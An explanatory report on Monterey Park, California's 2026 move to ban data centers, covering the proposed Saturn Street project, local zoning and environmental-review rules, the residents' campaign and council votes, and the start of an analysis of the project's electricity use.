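# Monterey Park's ballot measure to ban data centers

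## What happened in Monterey Park?

On 4 February 2026 the city council of Monterey Park, California, a suburb of about 60,000 people east of Los Angeles, voted unanimously to have its staff prepare a ballot measure banning data centers. A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses many networked computers to store and process data, mostly for users elsewhere. At this stage the council only directed staff to return with options on 4 March, as the City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Directs Staff to Explore Options* (2026) explained the next day. The vote came just after midnight, after a long and heated hearing, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026). That same day the only developer with a data center project in the city had threatened to sue if the council went ahead. Four weeks later the council put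 the measure on the ballot. The developer had withdrawn its application by the start of April, and the council banned data centers by ordinance in April and May. On 2 June voters made the ban permanent by approving Measure NDC with 88% of the vote, according to the official county count reported in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

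### The city

Monterey Park is at the western edge of the San Gabriel Valley, about seven miles from downtown Los Angeles (Lau, *Ballot Box Planning*, 2020). Its population is largely Asian and Latino, with a large Chinese community. The mayor said the council provides live translation at its meetings because some attendees are not fluent in English (*City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026*, 2026, machine-made transcript).

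The city is also densely populated. The election-data page *City of Monterey Park* gives a population of 61,096, and The Registry's *Monterey Park Voters Decide Measure NDC* gives an area of 7.7 square miles, or nearly 8,000 people per square mile. At that density, a large industrial building would have neighbors almost anywhere in the city. The developer, HMC StratCap 1977 Saturn, LLC, has ties to the Australian asset manager HMC Capital. It wanted to build in Saturn Park, a largely vacant business park. Homes, parks, shopping centers and a school are near the site, according to CALÓ News' *Monterey Park City Council Meeting (March 4)*.

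Five council members, each from a separate district, govern the city. In early 2026 they were Elizabeth Yang (mayor), Henry Lo (mayor pro tem, the mayor's deputy), Vinh Ngo, Jose Sanchez and Thomas Wong. The council sets policy, and a city manager, then Inez Alvarez, runs the staff. Timothy Hou, the director of community development, and Karl Berger, the city attorney, also appear often in the public record of the dispute. Hou's department handles planning, and Berger works for a private law firm.

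### Data centers and megawatts

Streaming, online shopping and cloud storage depend on data centers, which house rows of servers. The servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center also needs cooling equipment that runs day and night. Most large data centers have backup generators or batteries in case the grid fails, and some need their own electrical substation.

Artificial intelligence has sharply increased demand for data centers. Developers train AI models on thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and need more chips to run the finished models. These chips draw far more power than the servers behind an ordinary website. *'You're a liar.'*, a Los Angeles Times story by Christopher, cites an estimate by the real estate firm JLL that technology companies led by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were on course to spend $710 billion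 on data centers in 2026.

The industry describes a data center's size by its power demand, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is one million watts, and a watt measures how fast something uses electricity, much as miles per hour measure how fast a car covers distance. The total used over a period is energy, which utilities count in megawatt-hours. The Monterey Park project was to have a capacity of 49.5 MW, according to CoStar News' *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles* (2026). Running at full capacity for 24 hours, it would have used 1,188 megawatt-hours (49.5 × 24). News reports sometimes confuse the two units. Streetsblog LA, for example, wrote of nearly 50 megawatts "a day", but a megawatt is already a rate.

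Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, said the same amount of power would be enough for 40,000 homes. That allows each home about 1.2 kilowatts (thousands of watts) around the clock. The project was still small by the AI industry's standards. According to Christopher, the larger data centers now being planned need about 20 times as much power, or roughly 1,000 MW each.

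### Who decides what gets built

California cities control land use through a general plan, a zoning code and approvals for individual projects. The zoning code has to fit the general plan, and project approvals have to fit the zoning code. Different people have the power to change each of the three.

The general plan is a city's highest land use document. State law requires it to cover seven subjects, called elements. The City of Monterey Park's *City Attorney's Impartial Analysis Measure II* lists them as land use, circulation (roads and other transport), housing, conservation, open space, noise and safety. The land use element sets what may be built where. In most California cities the council can amend it after public hearings, but in Monterey Park only the voters can. Berger told the council in March 2026 to think of it as the city's "land-use constitution", CALÓ News reported.

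In March 2020, Monterey Park's voters rejected a new land use element, Measure II. That November they approved a revised version, Measure JJ, with 52% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure JJ, Land Use Proposition (November 2020)*. That version is now in force. It runs until 2040 and leaves the council to set the details by ordinance, according to the *City Attorney's Impartial Analysis Measure JJ* that the City of Monterey Park gave voters at the time.

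That detail is the zoning code, the part of the municipal code that divides the city into zones. It lists the permitted land uses in each zone and limits such things as building height and distance from the street. The council can change zoning by an ordinary majority, provided the result stays consistent with the general plan. An ordinance normally takes two readings at separate meetings and comes into force 30 days after the second. The Monterey Park council, for example, introduced *Ordinance No. 2270* on 3 September 2025 and adopted it two weeks later, having found that the zoning for Saturn Park did not match what voters had asked for in Measure JJ almost five years before. The ordinance widened the list of permitted uses to include developments that mix housing with business.

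A council that wants to act faster can pass an urgency ordinance, which takes effect immediately but needs four votes out of five. Cities often use these ordinances to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or processing applications for a particular land use. Monterey Park's council adopted its first moratorium on data centers on 21 January 2026, and it ran for 45 days (City of Monterey Park, *City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

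Beyond zoning, individual projects need their own approvals. For ministerial approvals, city staff check the plans against fixed standards and must approve whatever complies, without a hearing or a vote. For discretionary approvals, the planning commission or the council weighs the proposal and may turn it down. In Saturn Park, for example, an owner may build up to 40 feet or three stories under the standard limits but needs special permission to go higher. Hou described a more consequential case to the council in April 2026, in *MPK City Council Meeting* (2026): under the city's 2024 rules for Saturn Park, a "data processing facility" that met the standards could get ministerial approval, while a "data center" needed environmental review and the council's consent.

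These distinctions determine how long a ban lasts. A later council can lift a ban in the zoning code with three votes, but a ban in Monterey Park's land use element stays until the voters remove it. According to Hou, the council decided in February to prepare a ballot measure in addition to the new zoning it was already preparing because it thought a voter-approved ban would give stronger long-term protection. In *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition*, a letter to a lawyer who had asked for changes to the measure's wording, Berger (2026) confirmed that only voters may amend the land use element, though the council could still consider changes to the municipal code.

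The City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026) wrongly described the measure as a change to the municipal code. The resolution that the council adopted amends the land use element, according to the copy that the city clerk, Yee (2026), sent to Los Angeles County.

### Environmental review

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires a city to study a project's environmental effects before granting it a discretionary approval. Ministerial approvals are exempt.

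A city usually begins with an initial study of each possible effect. If it finds that the project will have no significant effect once the developer makes certain changes, the city can adopt a mitigated negative declaration, which records that finding and the changes. If the project could still have significant effects, the city must prepare an environmental impact report (EIR), a much fuller study in which it must compare alternatives to the project and answer the public's comments in writing.

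The city first chose the shorter document for the Saturn Park data center. The public could comment on it from 31 October to 2 December 2024, according to the City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice* (2025). The notice mentions mitigation for cultural resources, geology and soils, and hazardous materials, but not for noise, air quality or electricity use, which were among residents' main worries once they heard about the project. After complaints that the project was going ahead without a full EIR, the developer agreed to one. Its spokesperson called the decision voluntary in an interview with De Anda (2026) for *Voters could decide fate of proposed Monterey Park data center*.

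### Two routes to the ballot

The Monterey Park council wrote Measure NDC and voted to put it on the ballot under section 9222 of the state Elections Code. Residents can also propose measures, but one sponsored by the council doesn't require signatures.

Residents write the text of a citizens' initiative and qualify it by petition. In California, this usually requires signatures from 10% of a city's registered voters. *City of Monterey Park* lists 32,715 voters, so an initiative there would need about 3,300 signatures. Either kind of measure normally passes with a simple majority.

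In *Friends of Sierra Madre v. City of Sierra Madre* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that a measure a city council chooses to place on the ballot is subject to review under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), but one that residents qualify by petition is exempt. The Monterey Park resolution cites the case but finds that the ban needs no further review, mainly because a rule against building data centers will not itself cause any physical change to the environment.

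### Timeline

Seven months passed between the city's notice of a public hearing on the project and the June vote. Of the dates below, the month of the land purchase is the one a developer's executive gave to the council, as Huang reported for the public radio newsroom LAist in *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*. The 6 May date comes from *Monterey Park, California*, a machine-written digest of council meetings that contains errors elsewhere.

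| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | Voters approve Measure JJ, the present land use element | Ballotpedia |
| 2024 | The council adopts Ordinance 2253, which makes data centers in Saturn Park a separate category | *MPK City Council Meeting* |
| December 2024 | The developer buys the land at 1977 Saturn Street | Huang |
| 30 October 2025 | The city posts notice of a hearing on the project, set for 19 November | City of Monterey Park |
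| 21 January 2026 | The council adopts a 45-day moratorium | City of Monterey Park |
| 4 February 2026 | The council directs staff to prepare a ballot measure | *City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026* |
| 4 March 2026 | The council places the ban on the June ballot and extends the moratorium to 21 January 2027 | City of Monterey Park |
| 31 March 2026 | Date of the letter withdrawing the developer's application | Christopher |
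| 20 April 2026 | The council passes an urgency ordinance banning data centers and introduces two regular ordinances | *MPK City Council Meeting* |
| 6 May 2026 | The council adopts the two regular ordinances | *Monterey Park, California* |
| 2 June 2026 | Voters approve Measure NDC | Fox Business |

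## What was the proposed data center, and why did city rules allow it?

The developer planned to demolish a vacant office building at 1977 Saturn Street and build a 247,480-square-foot data center with a peak demand of nearly 50 MW. Saturn Park's zoning already allowed "data processing facilities", and city planners treated a data center as one of them. In November 2024 the council made data centers a separate category and required a negotiated contract for each one, but did not forbid them.

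### The site

The most detailed account of the project is the City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024), an environmental study published for comment in October 2024. The applicant was then SDCF Monterey Park, LLC, though the site plan already had StratCap's name on it.

The site covers 15.8 acres. Its two-story building dates from 1979 and housed a banking office and data center until 2016. La Loma Park and water tanks lie to the north, and offices lie to the south and west. Single-family homes adjoin the northwestern edge, where the developer planned a six-foot masonry wall and a planting strip at least three feet wide. On the site plan, the backup generator yard is about 183 feet from the nearest residential zone.

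Access to electricity helps explain why the developer chose Monterey Park. The utility Southern California Edison has a large substation, Mesa, just south of the site. Edison had roughly doubled the substation's capacity in the previous few years, and the upgrade played a big part in attracting data center developers, according to Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*.

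### The building and its equipment

The October 2024 study describes a one-story building 36 feet high, or 46.5 feet including the screens around the rooftop equipment. Seven data halls would hold 3,584 server cabinets, each drawing 10 kilowatts, for a total of about 36 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment would bring the building's maximum power draw to 49.9 MW. The servers would belong to private clients, who could move in existing machines or install new ones.

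News reports often give 49.5 MW instead. That matches a guest opinion by Je-Show Yang, an opponent of the project, who put its electricity demand at 434 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 49.5 MW.

Twenty-three air-cooled chillers on the roof would keep the servers from overheating. They would circulate coolant in a closed loop, so the cooling system should consume no water, according to the city's study. The project would also have its own 24,000-square-foot substation in the northeastern part of the site. ABC7's *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center* reported that Edison would have to build the substation, but according to the city's study the developer would own and operate it, and Streetsblog LA reported that the developer would pay for it. Edison's work would include seven or eight steel poles for a new 66,000-volt line and minor upgrades at two existing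 substations.

The study lists 14 diesel generators of 4 MW each for use if the grid failed. Twelve would carry the load and two would be spares, although twelve provide only 48 MW, slightly less than the stated maximum. Each of the 14 would have a 7,000-gallon tank, enough fuel for 24 hours, for a total of 98,000 gallons of diesel. Batteries would also keep the servers running in a power failure.

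Both the building and the number of generators later grew. The study lists the building at 218,400 square feet, while the hearing notice that the City of Monterey Park (2025) posted a year later lists it at 247,480, which is 13% larger. By February 2026, Streetsblog LA was reporting 24 generators instead of 14. The 2025 notice still relies on the study, which was open for public comment in late 2024. It is unclear whether the city revised its analysis for the larger project, or whether the 24 generators were the same size as the original 14.

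Up to 26 people would work in the building each day, so the developer wanted 68 parking spaces instead of the 848 that the zoning code required. It planned to remove about 186 of the 337 trees on the site and plant 77 new ones. Construction would take about two years.

HMC Capital also pledged to build a public park, according to Streetsblog LA. The 2024 study does not list a park among the site improvements, so the offer probably came later.

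### Measure JJ and the zoning code

In 2020, voters approved Measure JJ, which replaced Measure D from the 1990s. The new measure renamed the McCaslin Business Park "Saturn Park" and designated it for "Innovation/Technology". One of its goals, according to the City of Monterey Park's Ordinance 2270 (2025), was to fill the area with research, high-quality services and jobs in emerging industries.

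Measure JJ left the zoning to the council, so the council could allow any business in Saturn Park that fit that general description.

The city's 2024 study concludes that the site's land use designation permits data centers, although they are not among the main uses it lists: research and development, light manufacturing, service businesses, professional offices, entertainment, and breweries and similar producers. The proposed building was also within the land use element's limits, which allow a height of 40 feet and a floor area of up to 60% of the lot. It was 36 feet high without its rooftop equipment, and its floor area was 32% of the lot, or about 36% in the larger version.

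The zoning code was more explicit, listing "data processing facility" among the permitted uses for Saturn Park. According to Zoneomics' *Monterey Park City Zoning Code*, a commercial copy of the code, that list dates from 2020 and the definition of the term from November 2024. Until then, planners had room to read the term broadly. The October 2024 study says in one place that the zone permits data processing facilities and in another that it permits data centers, as though they were the same thing.

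The developer still needed the city's approval. Any project on a lot of more than one acre in Saturn Park required a conditional use permit, which the city had discretion to refuse. The first version of the site plan, from December 2023, was for such a permit. The project also had less parking than the city usually required, so the developer needed the city to apply a special zone, the Business Recovery Development Agreement Zone, to the site. The study therefore lists a development agreement, a contract between the city and the developer, among the approvals the project needed.

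In 2023, the council adopted the marketplace specific plan, a detailed set of rules for another area of the city. Hou told the council in April 2026 that the plan expressly allowed data centers as a primary use there, according to a machine-made transcript, City Council Transcripts' *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026, 7 p.m* (2026). The plan did not cover 1977 Saturn Street, but it shows that the council was open to data centers three years before it banned them. At the April meeting, a resident complained that the whole council had voted for a data center before voting against one. The council never voted on the Saturn Street project, so the complaint fits the 2023 plan better.

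### The 2024 moratorium

The city was processing the application by the spring of 2024. On 30 May, it sent a letter asking whether formal consultation about the project was appropriate under a state law that protects tribal cultural sites (City of Monterey Park, *Assembly Bill 52 Communications*, 2024).

Less than three weeks later, on 18 June, the council adopted Ordinance 2245, an urgency ordinance that halted new land use approvals throughout Saturn Park. Unlike the 2026 moratorium on data centers, this was a general moratorium. It was due to expire on 2 August, and on 17 July the council considered a staff proposal to extend it by ten and a half months. These details come from Citizen Portal's *City Council Considers Controversial Moratorium Extension for Saturn Park* (2024), a machine-written summary that needs checking against the video of the meeting.

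The city wanted time to plan for Saturn Park, an area that had struggled for years. More than 70% of its properties were unoccupied, according to another machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *City plans revitalization for long-vacant Saturn Park* (2024). The council had set up an advisory committee in May to collect residents' views on new zoning, and staff argued that a longer moratorium would give the committee time to finish.

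Two representatives of the developer spoke against the extension. Bryan Marsh, who ran StratCap's data center business, warned that a long moratorium could prevent the company from completing its purchase of the property by the 30 August deadline. James Pugh, its lawyer, proposed that the city exempt certain activities from the moratorium so the project could continue, and that the developer sign a development agreement offering additional benefits to the community.

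The summary does not record a vote on the extension, but work on the application continued. The architects issued a new site plan on 29 August, and the city published its environmental study on 31 October.

The advisory committee held four workshops between 29 July and 29 August. At the last one, it voted 8 to 1 to recommend a wider range of uses in Saturn Park while keeping all those the zoning already allowed, including data processing facilities. On 2 October the council told staff to draft new zoning that would widen the range of uses.

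### Ordinance 2253

The council dealt with data centers first. The City of Monterey Park (2024) gave notice of a hearing on 6 November to change the rules for data processing facilities, using the power Measure JJ had given the council. According to the notice, every future data center proposal would have its own environmental review.

The council adopted Ordinance 2252 on the day of the hearing and Ordinance 2253 two weeks later, on 20 November. The Zoneomics copy of the code cites both ordinances for the same definitions and data center rule, so Ordinance 2252 was probably an urgency version to cover the period before the regular ordinance took effect.

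Under the new definitions, a data center occupies one acre or more and houses a large group of networked computers for users both on and off the site. A data processing facility occupies less than an acre and typically handles data for use on the site. The code still listed data processing facilities among the permitted uses but allowed data centers only with a development agreement.

Hou later explained to the council how the two routes differed. For an applicant in Saturn Park, they worked as follows:

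| | Data processing facility | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Less than one acre | One acre or more |
| Users | Typically on the site | On and off the site |
| Approval | Ministerial, if the plans met fixed standards | A development agreement, which the council adopts by ordinance |
| Environmental review | None for a ministerial approval | Required |
| Could the council refuse? | No | Yes |

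At 15.8 acres, the Saturn Street project was clearly a data center. In July, its developer had offered to sign a development agreement, and in October the city's study had listed one among the necessary approvals. For this project, the ordinance mostly required what the developer and the city already expected.

But requiring a development agreement gave the council more freedom to refuse the project. When a council decides on a conditional use permit, it applies existing standards to one application and needs evidence to support a refusal. A development agreement is legislation, so the council can reject one for broader policy reasons. Berger relied on this point in February 2026, when he told Pugh in the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026) that the project needed both a development agreement and a zone change, and that courts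 were unlikely to interfere with the council's decision on either.

The ordinance can therefore be read as recognizing data centers as a legitimate use of Saturn Park and as settling that a large one needed the council's consent. Opponents of the project focused on the first point, and one told the council in February 2026 that the ordinance was invalid and needed to be repealed, according to *City Council Meeting Feb 4 2026*.

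The council adopted the wider zoning for Saturn Park in September 2025 through Ordinance 2270, which did not change the rules on data centers and data processing facilities.

Some residents suspected that the council had rezoned Saturn Park to help the developer. Their criticism centered on Thomas Wong, who had worked with the advisory committee and voted for Ordinance 2270. Wong had stayed out of decisions on the data center itself because his employer could earn significant revenue from the electricity it would use. In January 2026 he told the public that the rezoning had no connection with any data center project and had only added possible uses, according to City Council Transcripts' *City Council Meeting Jan 21 2026* (2026). The text of Ordinance 2270 supports his second claim. The ordinance made a data center no easier to approve, though the council could have used it to remove data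 centers from the zone and did not.

### The land purchase

The developer completed the purchase in December 2024, after either missing the August deadline that Marsh had mentioned or negotiating a later one. Marsh told the council in March 2026 that, before the purchase, city officials had assured the company that a data center would be viable there. LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers as it braces for possible lawsuit* quotes him but does not report who gave the assurances or what they were.

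The developer had reasons for optimism. City planners had found the project consistent with the general plan and the zoning. On 31 October, the city had also announced in its *Notice of Intent to Adopt a Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024) that it intended to approve the shorter form of environmental review.

However, none of this was an approval. The council had also passed Ordinance 2253 by December, so the code already required the council's agreement to any data center there when the developer bought the land. Berger told the council in March 2026 that the developer did not appear to have a vested project, meaning one with a legal right to go ahead even if the rules changed.

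### The application in late 2025

The project first reached the council's agenda in November 2025, almost a year after public comment on the environmental study closed. The developer had originally hoped to start construction by then. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

City staff appear to have been ready to support approval. In a letter of 4 February 2026, which the city published with Berger's reply, Pugh wrote that the staff report found the project would have no significant environmental effects. He also wrote that the city had drafted an ordinance for a possible approval, which stated that no further environmental review was necessary. Pugh was writing for the developer and threatening legal action, but his account is consistent with the study the city had published a year earlier.

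The hearing did not go ahead as planned. According to Berger's reply, the developer asked on 14 November to postpone it, and asked again on 3 December, when it also promised to inform the community about the project. The day before the second request, Pugh emailed council members a summary of the project with the subject line "Litigation Risk Letter".

The council moved the hearing to 21 January 2026. Oladimeji (2025), in *250,000 Feet Data Center Proposal in Monterey Park, California Faces opposition*, attributed the delay to public hostility and did not mention the developer's request. Both may have played a part, since the developer had reason to avoid a vote while opposition was growing.

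On 19 December the developer asked the council to postpone the matter indefinitely. The developer said it would work with the city to announce a community meeting, according to the City of Monterey Park's *Public Hearing Continued for Proposed Data Center Project in Monterey Park* (2025). In correspondence that Berger dates to 20 December, the developer also agreed to prepare an environmental impact report (EIR), which meant a longer wait for a decision.

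The city canceled the January hearing on the project and did not set a new date. On 21 January, the council instead adopted its first moratorium on data centers.

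## How did opposition to the project grow?

Most of the residents who fought the data center first heard of it in December 2025 or January 2026, more than a year after the city published its environmental study. A couple who had read the project file began working with a local activist group, and within two months their campaign could fill City Hall. On 21 January, two months after its agenda had included a hearing on whether to approve the project, the council voted for a moratorium and told staff to draft a ban.

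### How residents found out

Hrag Balian and Emily Chu, a married couple with backgrounds in technology, were among the first to look into the project. In November 2025 they belonged to a group chat that tracked federal immigration agents in the San Gabriel Valley. When someone there asked about a data center proposal in Monterey Park, nobody knew anything about it. The couple read more than a thousand pages of documents, some obtained through public records requests. They also went to a public hearing and found the council chamber empty, according to Resilience's *The ripple effects of organizing against data centers* (2026). The hearing was probably the 19 November meeting, for which the city had originally scheduled the project.

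Most other people heard about the project by chance. Steven J. Kung, who lives about 1,300 feet from the site, learned of it in December, when his husband showed him a social media post by the group San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action. LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center* reports that he was angry nobody had told him, although city planners had had the application for about two years. Speakers at the January council meeting said they had heard about the project from a dog groomer, a TikTok video or a neighborhood Facebook group, in some cases that same day. Katherine Torres, president of the Monterey Park Women's Club, said only one person at a recent club meeting had known about it. Torres was friendly with the council members and asked why none of them had mentioned it.

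The city had publicly disclosed the project. In October 2024 it sent a notice about its environmental study to public agencies and "interested parties". According to the campaign's Action Network petition, *No Data Centers in Monterey Park!*, at least one organization, Advocates for the Environment, sent comments. A year later, a second city notice gave the project's size and address and the time and place of the hearing. By January the city also had a web page with the project documents.

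But formal notices mainly reach people who are already looking for them. According to the petition, the developer submitted revised technical details on 27 October 2025, which left residents only 23 days to study them before the scheduled hearing. Kung complained that the city's newsletter had never mentioned the data center.

The city's terminology probably added to the confusion. Teresa, a nearby resident, told the council that when she asked officials about the proposal in 2024, they called it a data processing facility. Saturn Park already had some of those, so she thought little of it until she saw drawings of the building. Her account is consistent with the city's study, which used terms loosely.

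Residents also objected to the workshops the city held in the summer of 2024 on Saturn Park's future. Chu said that only about 40 people had voted on ideas there, that 19 of them had favored a data center, and that the city had used those votes to justify allowing one. The last claim is doubtful because the zoning code permitted data processing facilities before the workshops. But the developer had given a presentation at the workshops, while many nearby residents had not known about them. When council member Vinh Ngo said on 21 January that the dispute would never have come this far if a tenth of the audience had attended the workshops, people shouted back that they hadn't known.

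### The campaign

Balian and Chu took what they had found to San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, a racial justice group that activists founded in 2019. With its backing, they started a campaign called No Data Center Monterey Park. The campaign held dozens of teach-ins, the largest of which drew about 200 people, according to Resilience. Organizers explained the risks they saw in the project and how to submit a comment to the council, and asked people what they would rather have on the site. Volunteers put up yard signs and knocked on doors, speaking Spanish and Chinese as well as English. One resident told the council that she had been visiting elderly neighbors who spoke only Mandarin, and that her council member should have been doing this.

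The campaign published its petition in English and in traditional and simplified Chinese. It was an appeal to the council, not a petition to put a measure on the ballot. Balian said it went online on 10 January with a goal of 1,000 signatures, had 1,664 by 20 January and passed 3,300 on the evening of the 21st. He counted well over 1,000 signers from Monterey Park, or roughly a third. Most of the others came from elsewhere in the San Gabriel Valley. These are the campaign's own figures. Balian told the council that a thousand local names was close to the margin by which some of its members had won their seats.

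At first the petition's main demand was a full environmental impact report (EIR). A court can order an EIR if opponents make a "fair argument" that a project may have significant effects, even when the developer's consultants disagree. The organizers told residents that their signatures and testimony could help build the record for such an argument. Signatures alone would have helped little, because courts look for evidence of actual effects, but detailed comments on noise or emissions could have counted as evidence.

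The developer had already agreed to an environmental impact report (EIR) in December, as the organizers noted in a 21 January update. By 26 January, the petition on Action Network called for a permanent ban on data centers anywhere in the city. Letters to the council show a similar change. In mid-December and early January, many writers asked for a full EIR. On the morning of the January meeting, Shen (2026), in *City Council Written Communication*, asked the council to follow its moratorium with a vote to permanently block the data center.

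Many opponents believed the developer had chosen Monterey Park because of who lives there. "They see a small city full of Asians and Latinos," Kung told LAist, adding that the developer had assumed residents would not fight back. Several speakers asked why nobody was proposing a data center in wealthier San Marino or South Pasadena. The nearby Mesa substation and the zoning are enough to explain the choice, and nobody produced evidence that the developer had considered the city's demographics. Still, the suspicion brought in people who had never attended a council meeting and gave the campaign common ground with groups already working on immigration and housing.

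Opposition also came from neighboring communities. The Montebello Teachers Association, whose members work in schools near the site, passed a resolution asking for an EIR covering the effects on human health. The association opposed any data center close to the district's schools unless extensive research showed that students and staff would be safe. Residents of Alhambra, East Los Angeles and South San Gabriel also spoke at the January meeting. They could not vote in Monterey Park, but some lived closer to Saturn Street than many of the city's voters.

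### The supporters

The building trades unions were the project's best-organized supporters. David Hanson, who represented plumbers and steamfitters, told the council in January that the developer had reached agreements with unions on apprenticeships and local hiring. Godfrey Wachira of CREED LA, a construction labor coalition, said the work could lead to union careers for at-risk young people and people leaving prison. The developer expected more than 200 construction jobs, according to LAist, though the finished building would need few workers.

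The unions did not ask the council to approve the project immediately. In January Hanson supported both the moratorium and an environmental review, so that the city could hold the developer to its promises. The disagreement sharpened once a permanent ban was under discussion. De Anda reported that more union members came on 4 February and warned that a ban would mean giving up jobs. Hanson argued that the city should complete the environmental review before anyone made a decision.

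That meeting hurt relations between the two sides. According to Streetsblog LA, tradespeople resented the shouting and booing, and residents thought the unions had packed the room on the developer's behalf. Organized labor was also divided. A Teamster, a member of the Los Angeles teachers' union and a retired ironworker were among those who spoke against the data center at the two meetings.

A few residents supported the project, or at least wanted the city to consider it. Mark Rudholm, who had worked in data centers, said they were quiet and that the city badly needed the tax revenue. He welcomed a short moratorium to let tempers cool, and wanted the council to decide after the EIR. But another man who worked in a data center told the council that little money would circulate locally, because the work was mostly monitoring automated equipment and the customers were far away.

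Vincent Chang, a former city clerk, made the most careful case against the moratorium. In a letter, he supported a full environmental impact report but warned that halting an application already under way could look like changing the rules partway through and could expose the city to legal claims. He suggested finishing the review of this project and writing new rules only for later ones. At the meeting, he also asked how the city would pay for its parks, streets and police. His proposal would have left the council free to approve or reject the project, but by then most of the audience wanted it rejected.

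### The developer's outreach

On 19 December, after residents had been organizing for weeks, the developer promised a community meeting, but a month later it had not taken place. Kung told ABC7 that the company had made "no effort to educate the residents".

On 21 January the developer sent Laziza Lambert, who handled its community relations, to the council meeting. Lambert, the first to speak on the moratorium, said a website and community meetings were coming, pointed to a stack of flyers at the back of the room and left the podium to jeers. The developer promised in the flyer that the generators would be strictly regulated, water would be used efficiently and noise would be no worse than in an ordinary commercial area. Mayor Elizabeth Yang complained that nobody had given the council a copy and she had to ask for one.

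Residents also learned that the company had been writing to the council privately. Carrie, a resident and former deputy city attorney, said the public didn't see the lawyers' 2 December summary until around 20 December, after someone filed a records request. She asked the city to post all such letters immediately.

Lambert told LAist that the company planned to hold a town hall within a couple of weeks. It eventually arranged meetings for 28 February at a clubhouse in Barnes Park, next to City Hall. On 25 February the City of Monterey Park (2026) said publicly that the company had not told the council or staff about the meetings and that the city had no part in planning them. The company had promised in December to work with the city on such meetings. They were also very late, coming four days before the council was to consider the ballot measure.

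### The 21 January meeting

Ngo had asked for the moratorium, according to the City of Monterey Park. His district includes homes near the site. He told the council that he had met more than 25 residents at the home of Kung and his husband, Jesse Damon, and had promised to push for an environmental impact report. The moratorium was added to that proposal later.

The meeting fell on the third anniversary of a mass shooting in the city, and the council approved a design for a memorial before turning to the data center. Hundreds of people had come, many from a rally outside, and the city opened the lobby for the overflow. Yang had 95 requests to speak and warned that, at three minutes each, the comments would last until after midnight. Nearly 80 people had spoken by the fifth hour.

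Almost all of them opposed the project, and many said 45 days was too short. Some feared that one data center would lead to others because the developer owned another parcel on the same street. Damon, a public health researcher, wanted a health study that residents would help design. Others asked for housing on the site. Many promised to vote against any council member who supported the project.

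Carrie found a contradiction in the draft ordinance, which would have stopped the city from processing data center applications but also required the city manager to have the applicant prepare an environmental impact report. She argued that the city, not the developer, should choose and supervise the consultant for the report, because the developer's consultant had already concluded that the project would do no significant harm. City attorney Karl Berger replied that an independent consultant under contract to the city had reviewed the earlier study, but he recommended removing the sentence about the environmental impact report, and the council did.

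The council members had come to the meeting with different views:

| Council member | Before the meeting | On 21 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vinh Ngo | Had spoken in favor of the project | Proposed the moratorium and said he was reconsidering |
| Jose Sanchez | Had publicly raised concerns about data centers | Opposed the project and wanted an indefinite moratorium |
| Elizabeth Yang | Had taken no public position | Opposed the data center |
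| Henry Lo | Had kept his opinion to himself, to remain impartial | Had serious doubts and was willing to extend the moratorium |
| Thomas Wong | Had stayed out of decisions on the project | Supported the moratorium and was open to further measures |

The account of Ngo's earlier support comes from Torres, who had heard him speak at a Democratic club. Ngo did not dispute it, and said he had given the pros and cons and his position "at the time". Li (2026), in *City Council Written Communication*, had asked Wong to withdraw from the vote because he worked at Southern California Edison. Berger advised that Wong could take part, since the moratorium applied to data centers in general.

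Yang's statement was unexpected. She said that her mother and stepfather lived within a mile of the site, and that residents had given her plenty of information while the developer had given her none. Lo also blamed the company for failing to talk to the community. These reasons are hard to separate from the electoral threats the members had just heard for five hours, but the developer's silence made the decision easier to defend. The developer's lawyer later cited Yang's and Sanchez's statements as evidence of bias.

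Wong said he had received veiled and open threats of violence, and Lo asked the police to take a report after a speaker told the council to watch its back. Several opponents of the data center asked the crowd to stop shouting.

After midnight Berger changed the draft so that staff would prepare rules prohibiting data centers throughout the city. Wong moved the amended ordinance, also asking staff to look again at housing in Saturn Park, and the council passed it unanimously. Some people wanted an immediate ban, but Berger explained that the city first had to give at least 20 days' notice of a public hearing.

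Earlier in the evening, a resident who worked as a lawyer for Los Angeles County had suggested that if the council was afraid the developer would sue, it could let the voters decide instead. The council took up that idea two weeks later.

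## What would the data center have done to bills, water, air and city revenue?

At full capacity the data center would have used more than three times as much electricity as all the homes in Monterey Park. One project of this size would probably not have changed household electricity bills noticeably. It would have used little water, despite what many opponents feared. The most serious open question was pollution from its diesel generators, which the city left out of its main air quality calculations. The developer promised more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, but never signed an agreement that would have guaranteed it.

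### Electricity use

In its 2024 environmental study, the City of Monterey Park assumed that the building would draw its maximum of about 50 MW year-round, using 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. The city's consultants, the engineering firm Kimley-Horn, gave the peak demand as 49,999 "kilowatts per hour", which confuses power with energy, but their yearly total is correct.

The yearly total is an upper limit. Kimley-Horn expected the building to use 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers, compared with an industry average of 1.67 in 2019. At 1.2, the building would average about 43 MW, or 378,000 megawatt-hours a year, if it were full and its servers always drew their maximum of 36 MW. Actual use would probably have been lower still, because clients would have needed time to fill the building and their servers would not always have run at full power.

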